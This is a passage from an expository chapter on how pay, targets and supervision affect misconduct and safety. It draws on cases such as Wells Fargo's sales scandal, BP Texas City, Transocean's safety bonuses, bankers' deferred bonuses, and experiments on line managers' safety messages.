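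Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) came closer to isolating the effect of pay. They had loan officers at an Indian bank assess applications under different pay schemes. When pay rewarded the volume of lending, officers approved more applications and the quality of the loans fell. When pay rewarded good loans and penalised bad ones, officers examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions, though these effects were weaker when the pay was delayed. The effect of strong incentives therefore depended on whether bad loans reduced officers' pay.

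### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, forbade its staff to open accounts without customers' consent and dismissed thousands of people for this and similar misconduct. Yet for years it kept the sales targets that encouraged the misconduct. The most detailed account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The bank's independent directors hired a law firm for the investigation, which conducted 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. The directors had a stake in the findings, and Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that they had mostly passed over the board's own part in the scandal.

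The bank's branches aimed to sell each customer as many products as possible, such as current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. Headquarters usually raised sales targets every year. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked districts by sales, and employees could check their own scorecards at any time. Every January a campaign set higher daily targets. In Los Angeles, district managers dressed in costumes and formed two lines, and each manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and report the sales figure.

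The bonuses were fairly small. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Performance ratings and promotions also depended on sales, and witnesses said some people lost their jobs for missing targets.

The bank's rules against cheating were clear enough. In 2002 a task force wrote training material on the code of ethics, acceptable selling and the consequences of "gaming", the bank's word for manipulating or misrepresenting sales to earn pay or meet a goal. Gaming cases still rose from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. That year Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the regional branches, warned in an email that rewarding bankers for "sales per day alone" was "asking for trouble", but her targets continued to rise until 2013.

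The bank also enforced its rules, dismissing about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016. When the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned in 2013 that this came to about 1% of branch staff a year, he and Tolstedt were pleased because they thought the other 99% were honest. But the figure included only the people the bank had caught. The dismissals also left the targets in place, so replacements had to meet them too. Human resources executives grew so worried about the number of firings that in late 2013 the bank paused its active search for violations, hoping to find the cause first.

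The bank tried to measure what its targets left out. It tracked the share of new accounts that customers had put money into, and required bankers and managers to keep that share up. Some staff then moved customers' own money into the new accounts without asking them. A consulting firm later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that might have been unauthorised and funded in this way. Some employees also entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not survey customers who might give a poor rating. In the two-task model, care goes unpaid because nobody can measure it, whereas this bank paid for measures that stood in for care, and staff manipulated them.

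The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. From 2013 the bank lowered its targets a little and assigned more people to detect abuses, and by early 2016 allegations had fallen to 958 a quarter. Because the two changes overlapped, the figures don't show how much each contributed.

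Many people inside the bank complained. Regional leaders told Tolstedt that the targets were producing junk accounts. When one of them, Lisa Stevens, discussed sales pressure with the bank's chief risk officer, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him. It is less clear whether the bank punished ordinary employees for complaining. The directors' lawyers found no pattern of retaliation, but their review was limited and unfinished, and only three of the 11 former employees they approached agreed to speak. In 2017 the US Labor Department sided with employees in two cases. It ordered the bank to pay about $5.4 million to a Los Angeles-area manager fired after he reported suspected fraud, and $577,500 to a branch manager who had reported bankers for opening accounts without customers' consent. Both orders were preliminary, and the bank could contest them.

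In September 2016 the bank settled with two federal agencies and the Los Angeles city attorney for $185 million, according to 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings* (2017). It then abolished its product sales goals, and the board cancelled or took back more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk controls. The Department of Justice announced a further $3 billion settlement in 2020. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received probation. The Federal Reserve did not lift the cap on the bank's assets until June 2025.

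### Earnings forecasts and injuries

Targets also affect physical safety, sometimes through decisions made by senior managers. Stock market analysts publish forecasts of a company's earnings, and investors often punish a company that falls just short. A manager who expects to narrowly miss the forecast can put off spending on training and maintenance or ask people to work faster.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury records from American workplaces with the earnings of the firms that owned them. Firms that met or just beat earnings forecasts had more injuries and illnesses than firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. OHS Insider, a trade publication, puts the rates at about one worker in 24 for the first group and one in 27 for the second. After adjustment for other differences, injury rates were 5 to 15% higher in periods when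 a company met or just beat its forecast.

Firms that beat their forecasts by a wide margin had fewer injuries, although they should have had the most if busy years had simply raised both earnings and injuries. The extra injuries also coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, as one would expect if managers were straining to meet a forecast. This evidence is still correlational, and it covers only personal safety. Postponed maintenance might cause an explosion years later, in a quarter when the firm had no trouble meeting its forecast.

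Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at firms followed by more analysts. Those firms were also more likely to put safety clauses in the chief executive's contract. Analysts may notice a company's poor safety record and ask about it, but a forecast slightly out of reach still gives its managers a reason to cut corners that quarter.

### Reactors that earn nothing when idle

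Pressure for profit does not seem to have made American nuclear power more dangerous when states opened their electricity markets to competition. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared several measures of safety at these reactors before and after the sales, using the reactors that utilities had kept to estimate what would have happened without the sales. She found that safety improved at the sold reactors, even though they generated more electricity. Her article for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), more cautiously describes safety as no worse and possibly better. That is the safer reading, because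 fires and emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants are uncommon.

The old owners had less reason to keep their reactors running well. Benson (2019) explains in *Unbundling the Atom* that a utility with regulated prices earns a return on the capital it has prudently invested, and its profit depends little on how efficiently it operates. A company that sells power on the market earns nothing from an idle reactor. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor brings in $960,000 a day, and stopping it saves little because most of its costs continue. Davis and Wolfram (2011) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that deregulation and consolidation were associated with an increase of about 10% in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down.

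Many of the faults that force a reactor to stop, such as a failing pump or a leaking valve, are also safety problems, so an owner who repairs them early protects both revenue and the public. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the reward for output should be stronger when care and output help each other, as they do here. At Wells Fargo, by contrast, a banker who took time to find out whether a customer wanted a second account was likely to sell fewer accounts.

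The same loss of revenue can tempt an owner to postpone a shutdown that the reactor needs. In 2001 the American nuclear regulator wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could inspect the reactor's lid. The owner wanted to wait until a refuelling stop in the spring, and they agreed on February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a thin stainless lining. Preventive maintenance usually protects revenue, but the two can conflict when the work requires stopping a reactor that still seems to run well. Owners also have less financial reason to prevent a meltdown than the potential damage would suggest, because American law limits what they would have to pay for it.

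Hausman's comparison also reflects changes other than incentives. Companies that bought several reactors could move experienced staff and good procedures between them, which would improve safety under any system of pay. Her result is good evidence against the claim that profit-seeking owners must run reactors less safely, but weaker evidence that the profit motive itself made the reactors safer.

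### Separating pay from selection and pressure

A bonus can change how existing staff behave, or it can change who wants the job and who stays. The New England loan study largely rules out the second explanation, because Agarwal and Ben-David compared the same officers before and after the change. Approvals rose as soon as the scheme began. But a one-year pilot can't show what happens when a firm hires and promotes people under such a scheme for a decade. At Wells Fargo, at least 30% of branch staff left in every 12-month period the investigators examined between 2011 and 2015. Bankers with little experience became managers because they sold well, then taught the next group what had worked for them. The loan study may therefore understate the long-run effects of volume pay on a firm.

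Pressure from managers is harder to rule out. It probably mattered little in the Indian experiment, where the researchers set the pay and there was no branch target to meet. The New England branch managers sat on the committees that approved the loans, but their pay and prospects depended on the quality of the credit decisions, so they had no bonus to gain from pushing officers to lend more. Lending still rose. Pay can evidently change decisions even when managers don't demand results.

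Wells Fargo staff mostly blamed pressure. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of investigations that had ended in a dismissal or resignation. Employees often mentioned sales goals and managers who pressed for sales all day, but seldom mentioned bonuses. These accounts may understate the role of bonuses, because it is less embarrassing to admit acting out of fear than for an extra $250, but the directors' other evidence also pointed to pressure as the main cause.

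Incentives still mattered, because much of the pressure consisted of incentives. A banker who feared a bad rating or dismissal was responding to a penalty that depended on results, even if no bonus was involved. The managers who applied the pressure had targets too, and sales made up a third of what district managers had to achieve for their own incentive pay. The daily rankings and the run to the whiteboard instead made people who sold little lose standing in front of their colleagues. The bank used the same sales figures for all of this, so we can't tell from its records how much misconduct would have remained if it had abolished the bonuses and kept the rankings.

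## Bonuses paid for safety

A firm that worries about the effect of its output bonuses could also pay for safety. In the two-task model, this works if the firm can measure care. In practice, most firms that try it reward low injury rates, because they already count injuries.

### Trading stamps at two mines

The best evidence for safety bonuses comes from two open-pit mines, a uranium mine at Shirley Basin in Wyoming and a coal mine in the Navajo area of Arizona. One lost about eight times as many working days to injuries as the average American mine, and the other about three times as many. *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance* (Fox, Hopkins and Anger, 1987) describes a reward scheme that began at Shirley Basin in 1972 and at Navajo in 1975 and ran for more than a decade at each.

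Each month, miners who had no injury that made them miss a day's work or need a doctor received trading stamps, which nearby stores exchanged for household goods. Everyone under the same line manager received extra stamps if nobody in the group had been hurt. A truck driver at Shirley Basin could earn 1,000 stamps a month this way, and a spice rack cost 3,000. Committees of workers and managers also awarded 500 to 25,000 stamps for safety suggestions that the mine adopted and for acts that prevented accidents.

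An injured miner lost their individual stamps for one to six months, depending on how many workdays they missed. The rest of the group lost their shared stamps until the miner came back, or for a month if the miner came back sooner. Damage to equipment carried similar penalties. Anyone who failed to report an accident or injury lost a month's stamps, and the rest of the group lost their shared stamps for that month.

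| | Shirley Basin | Navajo |
|---|---|---|
| Days lost to injury, as a share of the earlier level | 11% | 2% |
| Lost-time injuries, as a share of the earlier level | 15% | 32% |
| Yearly cost of accidents and injuries before the scheme | $294,000 | $368,000 |
| Yearly cost during the scheme | $29,000 | $39,000 |
| Saving per dollar spent on stamps | $18 to $28 | $13 to $21 |

The mines were not randomly assigned to the scheme. Fox designed it as Shirley Basin's safety engineer, the companies paid for the research, and injuries at Shirley Basin were already falling before it began. Mines also tend to adopt such schemes after a bad period, when some improvement is likely anyway, though such improvement would be unlikely to last 11 or 12 years. The most convincing result is the fall in equipment damage, because damage is harder to hide than a minor injury and outside auditors checked the repair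 costs. This fall accounted for 80 to 90% of the money saved.

The fall in days lost is weaker evidence of less severe injuries than Fox and colleagues suggest, because the scheme also gave miners a reason to return to work early. A miner who came back after two days lost one month's stamps instead of as many as six, and coworkers got their own stamps back sooner. At Navajo, the average absence per injury fell to about a sixteenth of its earlier length, which could reflect fewer serious accidents, people returning before they had healed, or both. The fall in deaths is harder to explain this way. Navajo had two deaths in the five years before the scheme and none during 11 years of it, compared with about four expected at the old rate.

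The stamps also supplemented regular training and weekly inspections, and Fox and colleagues warn that the scheme might not work without that training and those inspections.

### Paying people not to report

Firms that copy only the injury-rate part of such a scheme can end up paying workers not to report injuries. If each of 20 workers will lose a $500 bonus when anyone in the group reports an injury during the year, one report costs the group $10,000.

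If each of the 20 workers has a 5% chance of being hurt, the group has about a 36% chance of earning the $500 bonus for each member. A worker who halves that personal risk by taking more care raises the group's chance by just under one percentage point, which is worth about $5 to the worker. If nobody has reported an injury by December and the worker then cuts a hand, keeping quiet is worth $500 to the worker and $9,500 in total to the other 19. Each of them could offer the worker $50 to say nothing and still come out $450 ahead. They are more likely to make it clear that they would disapprove of a report, so peer pressure, which can also discourage shortcuts, discourages workers from reporting injuries.

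*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, estimates that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded low injury rates in 2010, while 14% rewarded behaviour such as suggesting improvements. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials interviewed for the report thought that rewarding low injury rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries, especially when the injury was easy to hide, the reward was large or a whole team stood to lose it.

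Only two of the studies the GAO found had examined how rewards affected reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one, a survey of nurses, looked at rewards for low injury rates. Both relied on workers' own accounts of what people reported, so they are weak evidence that rewards don't discourage reporting. Researchers need medical records to identify people who didn't report an injury, but they rarely have access to them.

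American government databases may miss about 60% of work injuries, according to research cited by E&MJ, a mining magazine, which lists fear of losing an injury-rate reward among the common explanations. That figure doesn't measure the effect of bonuses, since workers may also fear dismissal and employers may leave injuries out of their records. Some employers have a commercial reason to want a low injury rate. The GAO found that among manufacturers doing contract work, 38% of those whose customers had asked for their injury rates offered injury-rate rewards, compared with 13% of the others.

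People who run hazardous firms seem to recognise that safety bonuses can do harm. *Rewarding safety performance* (Chadwick-Jones, 2022) reports interviews with senior leaders from 27 companies, 26 of which described harmful effects, particularly under-reporting. About 85% of the oil and gas companies in the sample still linked bonuses to safety results, compared with about 20% in aviation and nuclear power. Her team then interviewed 48 employees of a multinational energy company. Many thought the bonus could lead people to hide incidents or classify them as less serious, and nearly all thought it did nothing tangible for safety. They couldn't see how their own work affected a company-wide figure. The company later dropped the injury rate from its bonus.

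These are opinions from a small number of firms, but they fit the example of the 20 workers, who gained almost nothing by being careful and a lot by not reporting. The mines differed in that their prizes were small, their groups were local, and failing to report carried its own penalty, and these differences may have mattered.

Firms can instead reward things that workers control. According to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012), the federal workplace safety agency suggests modest rewards for spotting hazards or helping to investigate near misses. Houette and colleagues interviewed 41 people in the oil and gas industry, many of whom preferred recognition, training or better care from the company to material prizes. By contrast, *Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control* cites several studies in which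 money worked better than other rewards, although its effect faded.

### Texas City

Even an accurately reported injury rate is a poor guide to the chance of an explosion. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

BP's Texas City refinery had linked workers' bonuses to low injury rates. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that costs accounted for about half of the site's bonus formula and safety for a tenth, and that the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries. That rate had been improving. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reviewed BP's American refineries the same year and concluded that the company had mistaken better injury rates for evidence that process safety was under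 control. The panel also found that workers at Texas City feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions.

BP's mistake is easy to make because ordinary accidents dominate the total. A refinery might have 38 injuries a year from falls and hand tools, and two from leaks. If a campaign about ladders and gloves halves the first group to 19 while neglected pipes double the second to four, total injuries fall from 40 to 23, and everyone gets a bonus for the reduction. Psych Safety's *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* cites a real example from Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist (not the Hopkins of the mine study). He found that the Longford gas plant in Australia had an impeccable record on lost-time injuries but managed its major hazards quite poorly.

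### Transocean's best year for safety

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, nine of whom worked for its owner, Transocean. The company then told shareholders that, by its own statistics, 2010 had been its best year ever for safety. When the American securities regulator asked what this claim was based on, Transocean (2011) explained how it had calculated executives' bonuses.

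Safety counted for a quarter of the bonus. Half of that quarter depended on the rate of recordable injuries and half on a "potential severity" rate. For the severity rate, an incident that might have needed only minor first aid scored 1, and one that might have killed somebody scored 30, the highest score. The company added up the scores, multiplied the total by 200,000 and divided it by the hours worked.

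| | Target | 2010 result | Payout under the formula | Payout after the board's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Potential severity rate | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Safety part as a whole | | | 115% | 67.4% |

The disaster could hardly affect either rate. If Transocean's employees worked 40 million hours that year (an assumed figure), nine deaths scored at 30 each would have added only 1.35 to the severity rate and 0.05 to the injury rate. A company with more than 100 rigs could offset those increases by preventing other incidents, such as dropped tools. The scale also gave an accident that could kill a whole crew the same score as one that could kill a single person.

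The board's pay committee could override the formula, and it cancelled the half based on recordable injuries because of the deaths. A year earlier, it had cancelled executives' bonuses altogether because of fatal accidents in four regions. For 2010, the executives received 44.8% of their target bonus. Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) puts the chief executive's bonus at $374,062, including roughly $140,000 for safety. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reports that, after the press coverage, the senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

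### Rewarding the control of major hazards

*Risky Rewards*, a book by Hopkins and his colleague Sarah Maslen, is about how to use bonuses to help prevent disasters of this kind. They observe that bonuses for financial results usually far outweigh those for safety, especially at the top of a company. They examine four remedies. A firm can delay bonuses by some years, so that executives have a stake in what happens later. It can tie bonuses to measures of how well it controls catastrophic risk, or reward senior managers for their own work on that risk. It can also recognise people who report problems that might lead to disaster, which reverses the incentive that injury-rate bonuses create.

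The hard part is finding good measures. After Texas City, the Baker panel recommended counting fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries. In *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, written for the Chemical Safety Board's Macondo inquiry, Hopkins points out that these counts work only where such events are common, since a rise from one leak to two may be chance. A site with few leaks should instead check the defences it relies on, for example by testing whether relief valves open and counting how often operators exceed safe limits.

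For drilling, he suggests counting "kicks", surges of fluid into a well that can lead to a blowout, and timing how quickly crews notice them. At Macondo, the crew took about 40 minutes. The same rig had missed another kick for 33 minutes just over a month earlier, so this measure might have given a warning while the injury rate looked fine.

Hopkins expects people to manipulate any measure that affects their pay, as Wells Fargo's bankers did when they funded accounts without customers' permission. The size of a gas leak depends on estimates of pressure, duration and the size of the hole, so an engineer can choose estimates that make the leak look small. Kicks are harder to hide, and instruments on the rig record response times automatically.

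Money may not be the main reason these bonuses have an effect. Maslen and Hopkins, in *Do incentives work?*, studied 11 companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining. Many people disliked the idea that money might influence safety decisions, but the researchers conclude that bonuses influence managers' priorities partly because managers want approval and recognition. Managers can see from a bonus what the company values. If so, a firm that pays for profit but not for safety also shows them what it values, and some of the employees Chadwick-Jones interviewed wanted to keep safety in the bonus for that reason. These findings don't show that such bonuses prevent disasters.

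In March 2024, two months after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing changed the annual bonus for staff in its commercial aircraft division so that 60% of it depended on safety and quality. Until then, financial results had determined 75% of the bonus, and operational goals, including safety and quality, had shared the other 25%. In the defence and services divisions, financial results still determined 75%, but the rest now depended only on safety and quality.

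The results since then are encouraging but hard to attribute to the bonus. In October 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing raise 737 production from 38 aircraft a month, the limit it had set after the accident, to 42. By then Boeing had also slowed its production lines and expanded training, and the agency was watching its factories more closely. If the new weights tie the bonus to defects that mechanics record themselves, the bonus can suppress reports, just as an injury-rate bonus does. Some Boeing employees already feared retaliation for speaking up.

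### Deferral and clawback in banks

The practice of deferring bonuses comes from banking, where a loan can earn someone a bonus years before it goes bad. The bank holds back part of the bonus and pays it in instalments, often partly in shares. If harm comes to light in the meantime, the bank can reduce or cancel what it still owes, which is known as malus. It can also demand back money it has already paid, which is known as clawback, but recovering that money is harder because the banker may have spent it or may go to court.

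Regulators in many countries introduced rules on bankers' bonuses after the 2008 financial crisis. *Bonus regulation* (Angeli and Gitay, 2015), by Bank of England staff, describes the aim as aligning employees' incentives with the long-term health of banks. The European Union, which then included Britain, also capped bonuses at 100% of salary, or 200% if shareholders agreed, for senior bankers and others who took large risks.

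There is little evidence on whether pay rules made banks safer. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) wrote that it was still limited after ten years, although some studies had linked the introduction of the rules to lower risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) finds no empirical evidence that pay restrictions are necessary or sufficient to curb risk. Both can be right, since banks also had to hold more capital after the crisis, and that could explain a fall in risk that coincided with the pay rules.

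People care less about money they will receive later, which is one weakness of deferring bonuses. Strong incentives had less effect on the Indian loan officers when the bank delayed the pay. Institutional Investor also reports research by PwC and the London School of Economics in which executives heavily discounted deferred pay. A banker who discounts the future by 15% a year values £100,000 due in four years at about £57,000. The threat of losing the bonus is therefore weaker, and the bank may have to offer more to keep the banker.

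This may have happened in Britain. A Bank of England study of six major banks, which Fortune (2022) describes, found some evidence that longer deferral raised total pay. The cap on bonuses left total pay about the same but shifted it towards salaries, which a bank can't easily cut when a decision turns out badly.

Economic models also suggest limits to what deferral can do. A modelling study described in a World Economic Forum article (2015) found that a bonus cap reduced the incentive to take risks more than deferral and clawback did, though it did not try to establish how much risk was too much. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, finds that a moderate period of deferral reliably improves risk management only when managers have good alternatives elsewhere, and that a very long one makes it worse. Paying in shares has a separate drawback for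 staff whose job is to find problems, such as risk evaluators at AI companies, because bad news lowers the value of their pay.

### Britain loosens its rules

Britain abolished its cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023 and shortened the deferral period in October 2025. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025), the most senior bankers now wait four years for their full bonus instead of up to eight, and can receive the first instalment after one year instead of three.

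In the Bank of England's *PS21/25* (2025), the two financial regulators said they wanted British rules to be simpler and closer to those of other countries, so that banks could compete for staff. They also hoped that banks would move pay from salaries back into bonuses, which banks can cut. They found that 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking in recent years had come to light within four years, but fewer than half within three.

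Those figures support a four-year minimum over a three-year one, but the new payment schedule makes them less reassuring. For a senior manager with a £1 million bonus, the old rules deferred 60%, or £600,000. The new ones defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, or £468,000 in total. If the bank pays in equal yearly instalments and a disastrous loan comes to light three and a half years after the award, the bank would still hold £480,000 under the old schedule but only £117,000 under the new one. Since more than half of bad outcomes take over three years to appear, the bank will often have little left to withhold under the new schedule.

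The regulators accept that with shorter deferral, more problems could emerge after the last payment. They expect banks to freeze a person's payments during an investigation, claw back bonuses already paid, and reduce other bonuses the person is due. A bank can also choose a longer deferral period. In the new rules, the regulators ask banks to consider cutting the pay of managers higher up when something goes wrong, but they declined to define when such a cut would be reasonable.

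## Line managers and their discretion

Staff learn mostly from their line manager which of a firm's written priorities really count. A refinery's procedures might require a gas test before welding, while its production plan calls for the weld to be finished by noon. A manager who asks how the weld is going but never asks about the gas test shows staff that the deadline matters more, without contradicting either document.

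Zohar and Polachek (2014) argue in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* that workers pay most attention to moments when safety and output conflict. Most companies put safety first in their formal policies, so workers learn little from them about how a manager will react to a delay. Zohar (2014) reports in *Supervisory Messages as Leverage for Safety Climate Improvement* that in 413 high-risk workgroups, about two-thirds of observed behaviour was safety-oriented, but only 19% of daily discussions were. Zohar and Luria found that groups within a single company differed in safety climate, and attributed this to managers' discretion.

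Written rules often explicitly give managers this discretion. Frey, Adams and colleagues (2022) cite the Bank of England's staff handbook, under which an employee's manager responds to misbehaviour with a written warning. If the problem continues, the consequences may include a final warning, dismissal, demotion or a pay cut. Much misbehaviour falls between an honest mistake and a crime, and managers are often unsure what to do about it.

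Performance reviews give managers another way to set priorities. In an invented example, a firm's review form gives safety 60% of the marks and output 40%, each scored from 1 to 5. One manager has seen no accidents and gives everybody 4 for safety. Another watches people work and bases each safety score on what they do.

| Technician | Output score | Safety score, same for all | Overall | Safety score, from observation | Overall |
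|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and slow | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Fast and careless | 5 | 4 | 4.4 | 2 | 3.2 |

Both managers follow the form, but they rank the technicians in opposite orders. A criterion affects the ranking only if people's scores on it differ, so giving everyone a 4 for safety means safety has no effect. This is also easier for the manager, who receives output figures automatically but has to watch someone's work and defend a judgement about it before giving a low safety score.

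The example also shows the main argument for discretion. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task model, the employer cannot measure care. But a manager who works alongside the crew can often judge it fairly well, and can reward it in a review even when no formula could.

### Managers who change firms

Managers at different firms work under different rules and pay schemes, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in conduct is due to the managers. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct*, tried to isolate the managers' effect at American financial advisory firms. Their data cover about 137,000 people licensed to manage branch activities, at nearly 71,000 branches, between 2007 and 2017. They measured the share of a branch's employees with a recorded case of misconduct each year, such as an unsuitable investment recommendation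 or an unauthorised trade, and found an average of 1%.

The method relies on managers who change employers, as just over half of them did. In the paper's example, a manager's branch has a misconduct rate of 0.75% at firm A, and the manager then moves to a branch of firm B with a rate of 1%. The method attributes the extra 0.25 percentage points to firm B. It can then separate the firm's influence from the manager's even for managers who never moved. If one of them runs a branch of firm B with a rate of 0.5%, the method attributes 0.25 points to the firm and the other 0.25 to the manager. The full model does this for thousands of firms at once, after adjusting for the city and year and for the experience, qualifications and past misconduct of the staff.

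Managers accounted for 16% of the variation in misconduct and firms for 7% in a model that treated each firm's influence as constant over 11 years. That model leaves out changes within a firm, such as a new bonus scheme. When the economists let each firm's influence vary from year to year, the firms' share rose to 17%, while the managers' share stayed at 16%.

The 16% probably overstates the influence of managers. The model fits a separate figure to each of about 131,000 managers. With 1.2 million records, that many figures would account for about 11% of the variation even if misconduct were spread randomly across branches, and the figures for firms would account for about 1%. Subtracting these amounts leaves 5% for managers and 6% for firms. This correction is rough because managers at the same branch share a misconduct rate, so their records are not independent.

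The study's significance tests also give weaker evidence of managers' influence than the ratio suggests. The test statistic should be about 1 if managers make no difference, and in the main model it is 1.01. With so many records, that is still statistically significant, while the firms' statistic of 0.26 is not. The result reverses in the version where firms' influence varies by year, with the managers' statistic at 1.00 (not significant) and the firms' at 2.12 (clearly significant). These results make it unwise to conclude from this study that managers matter twice as much as firms.

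A simpler comparison in the same paper gives better evidence that managers affect misconduct. Misconduct rose at branches whose new manager came from a branch with an above-median misconduct rate, but not at branches whose new manager came from a branch with a lower rate. The difference was 0.1 percentage points, or a tenth of the average rate. Part of it may be due to the firms, since a firm that is becoming laxer may also be less careful about whom it appoints as manager.

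Hiring is one way managers could have this effect. Differences between managers explained about six times as much of the variation in the share of recruits with past misconduct as differences between firms did. Advisers with such a record are about five times as likely as others to commit misconduct. Branches with more past offenders had more new misconduct, but this link shrank by over two-thirds once the model included who managed the branch. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that how much attention managers give past offenders affects whether those advisers reoffend. Another possible explanation is that lax managers both hire more offenders and tolerate more misconduct from everybody else.

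Managers' own training may matter too. A 2010 change cut the share of the advisers' exam that covered rules and ethics from 80% to 50%. Among branches with a single manager, the misconduct rate was about 0.34 percentage points lower where the manager had taken the older exam rather than the newer one. That would be a large effect, but chance alone would produce a difference of this size about one time in 15.

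Firms also decide how much discretion their managers have. Managers had 9.5 times as much influence as firms at branches more than 500 miles from headquarters, and 1.7 times as much at closer ones. The published version, *The Effect of Supervisors on Employee Misconduct* (2024), reports that managers' influence declined after firms greatly improved their internal controls. Some of the influence the model attributes to managers is therefore a result of limited oversight from head office.

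### Telling managers what their staff hear

Experiments that change what managers do avoid much of this difficulty. In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, Zohar (2002) asked workers at a metal-processing plant about their latest conversation with their manager. Each week he told the managers of 18 groups how often safety had come up, and gave no such feedback to the managers of 18 others. The managers' superiors also saw the figures and used them to make clear that safety was a priority. In the groups whose managers got feedback, the share of conversations that touched on safety rose from 9% to 58%. Minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs in these groups, and both changes held up in the period after the feedback ended, while the other 18 groups did not change.

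Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, then tried the idea at an oil refinery, a pasta and baked goods plant, and a dairy plant, with 556 workers and 49 line managers in all. Every two weeks for three months, the managers' superiors told them how they ranked against one another, expressed approval or disapproval, and set goals for the next fortnight. Observers recorded a short list of behaviours, such as using spark-free tools or cleaning up spilt oil.

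At the refinery, the share of conversations that touched on safety rose from 25–35% to 65–70%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 20–30% of what the observers saw to almost nothing. At the pasta plant, where a new majority owner was already pressing for safety, the share of safety conversations rose from 54% to 68%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 16% to almost nothing. At the dairy, the share of safety conversations rose from 15% to nearly 50%, but about 30% of the observed behaviour was still unsafe at the end. All these improvements lasted through the four months of follow-up.

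The dairy workers' most persistent habit was jamming doors open. Keeping doors shut was the most tiresome rule to follow, because a worker with a cart had to stop on both sides of each one, and breaches still averaged 40%. This fits the decision rule for shortcuts, in which a manager's attention has to outweigh the effort of following a rule. However, none of the three plants had a control group, and workers may have behaved better because observers visited twice a week. The researchers also did not measure injuries.

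Zohar and Polachek's trial is the strongest of the series because they assigned managers at random. It took place at an Israeli heavy-manufacturing company with 364 workers in 26 teams. Researchers telephoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked how important their manager had seemed to consider safety, speed and teamwork when they last spoke. A graduate student then met privately with half of the managers to show them the results and ask them to set goals. Each had two sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. Two safety consultants who did not know which managers had been assigned to the sessions inspected the teams' work areas before and after.

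| Measure | Feedback, before | Feedback, after | No feedback, before | No feedback, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in latest conversation (1 to 3) | 1.84 | 2.78 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in latest conversation (1 to 3) | 2.27 | 1.41 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Workers' reports of their own safe behaviour (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
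| Consultants' safety score (1 to 10) | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

The consultants' scores are the most convincing result, since they do not depend on workers' opinions of their managers. Managers also talked less about speed, and workers reported a lighter workload, so part of the improvement may be due to less pressure for output.

The trial has some weaknesses. One manager refused to take part, and the researchers replaced his team with another. Some of the averages they report for teamwork messages are below 1, the lowest point on the scale, so at least that part of the data contains an error. They did not measure injuries, and the last survey took place six to eight weeks after the sessions ended. They had planned another a year later but had to cancel it when the company changed hands.

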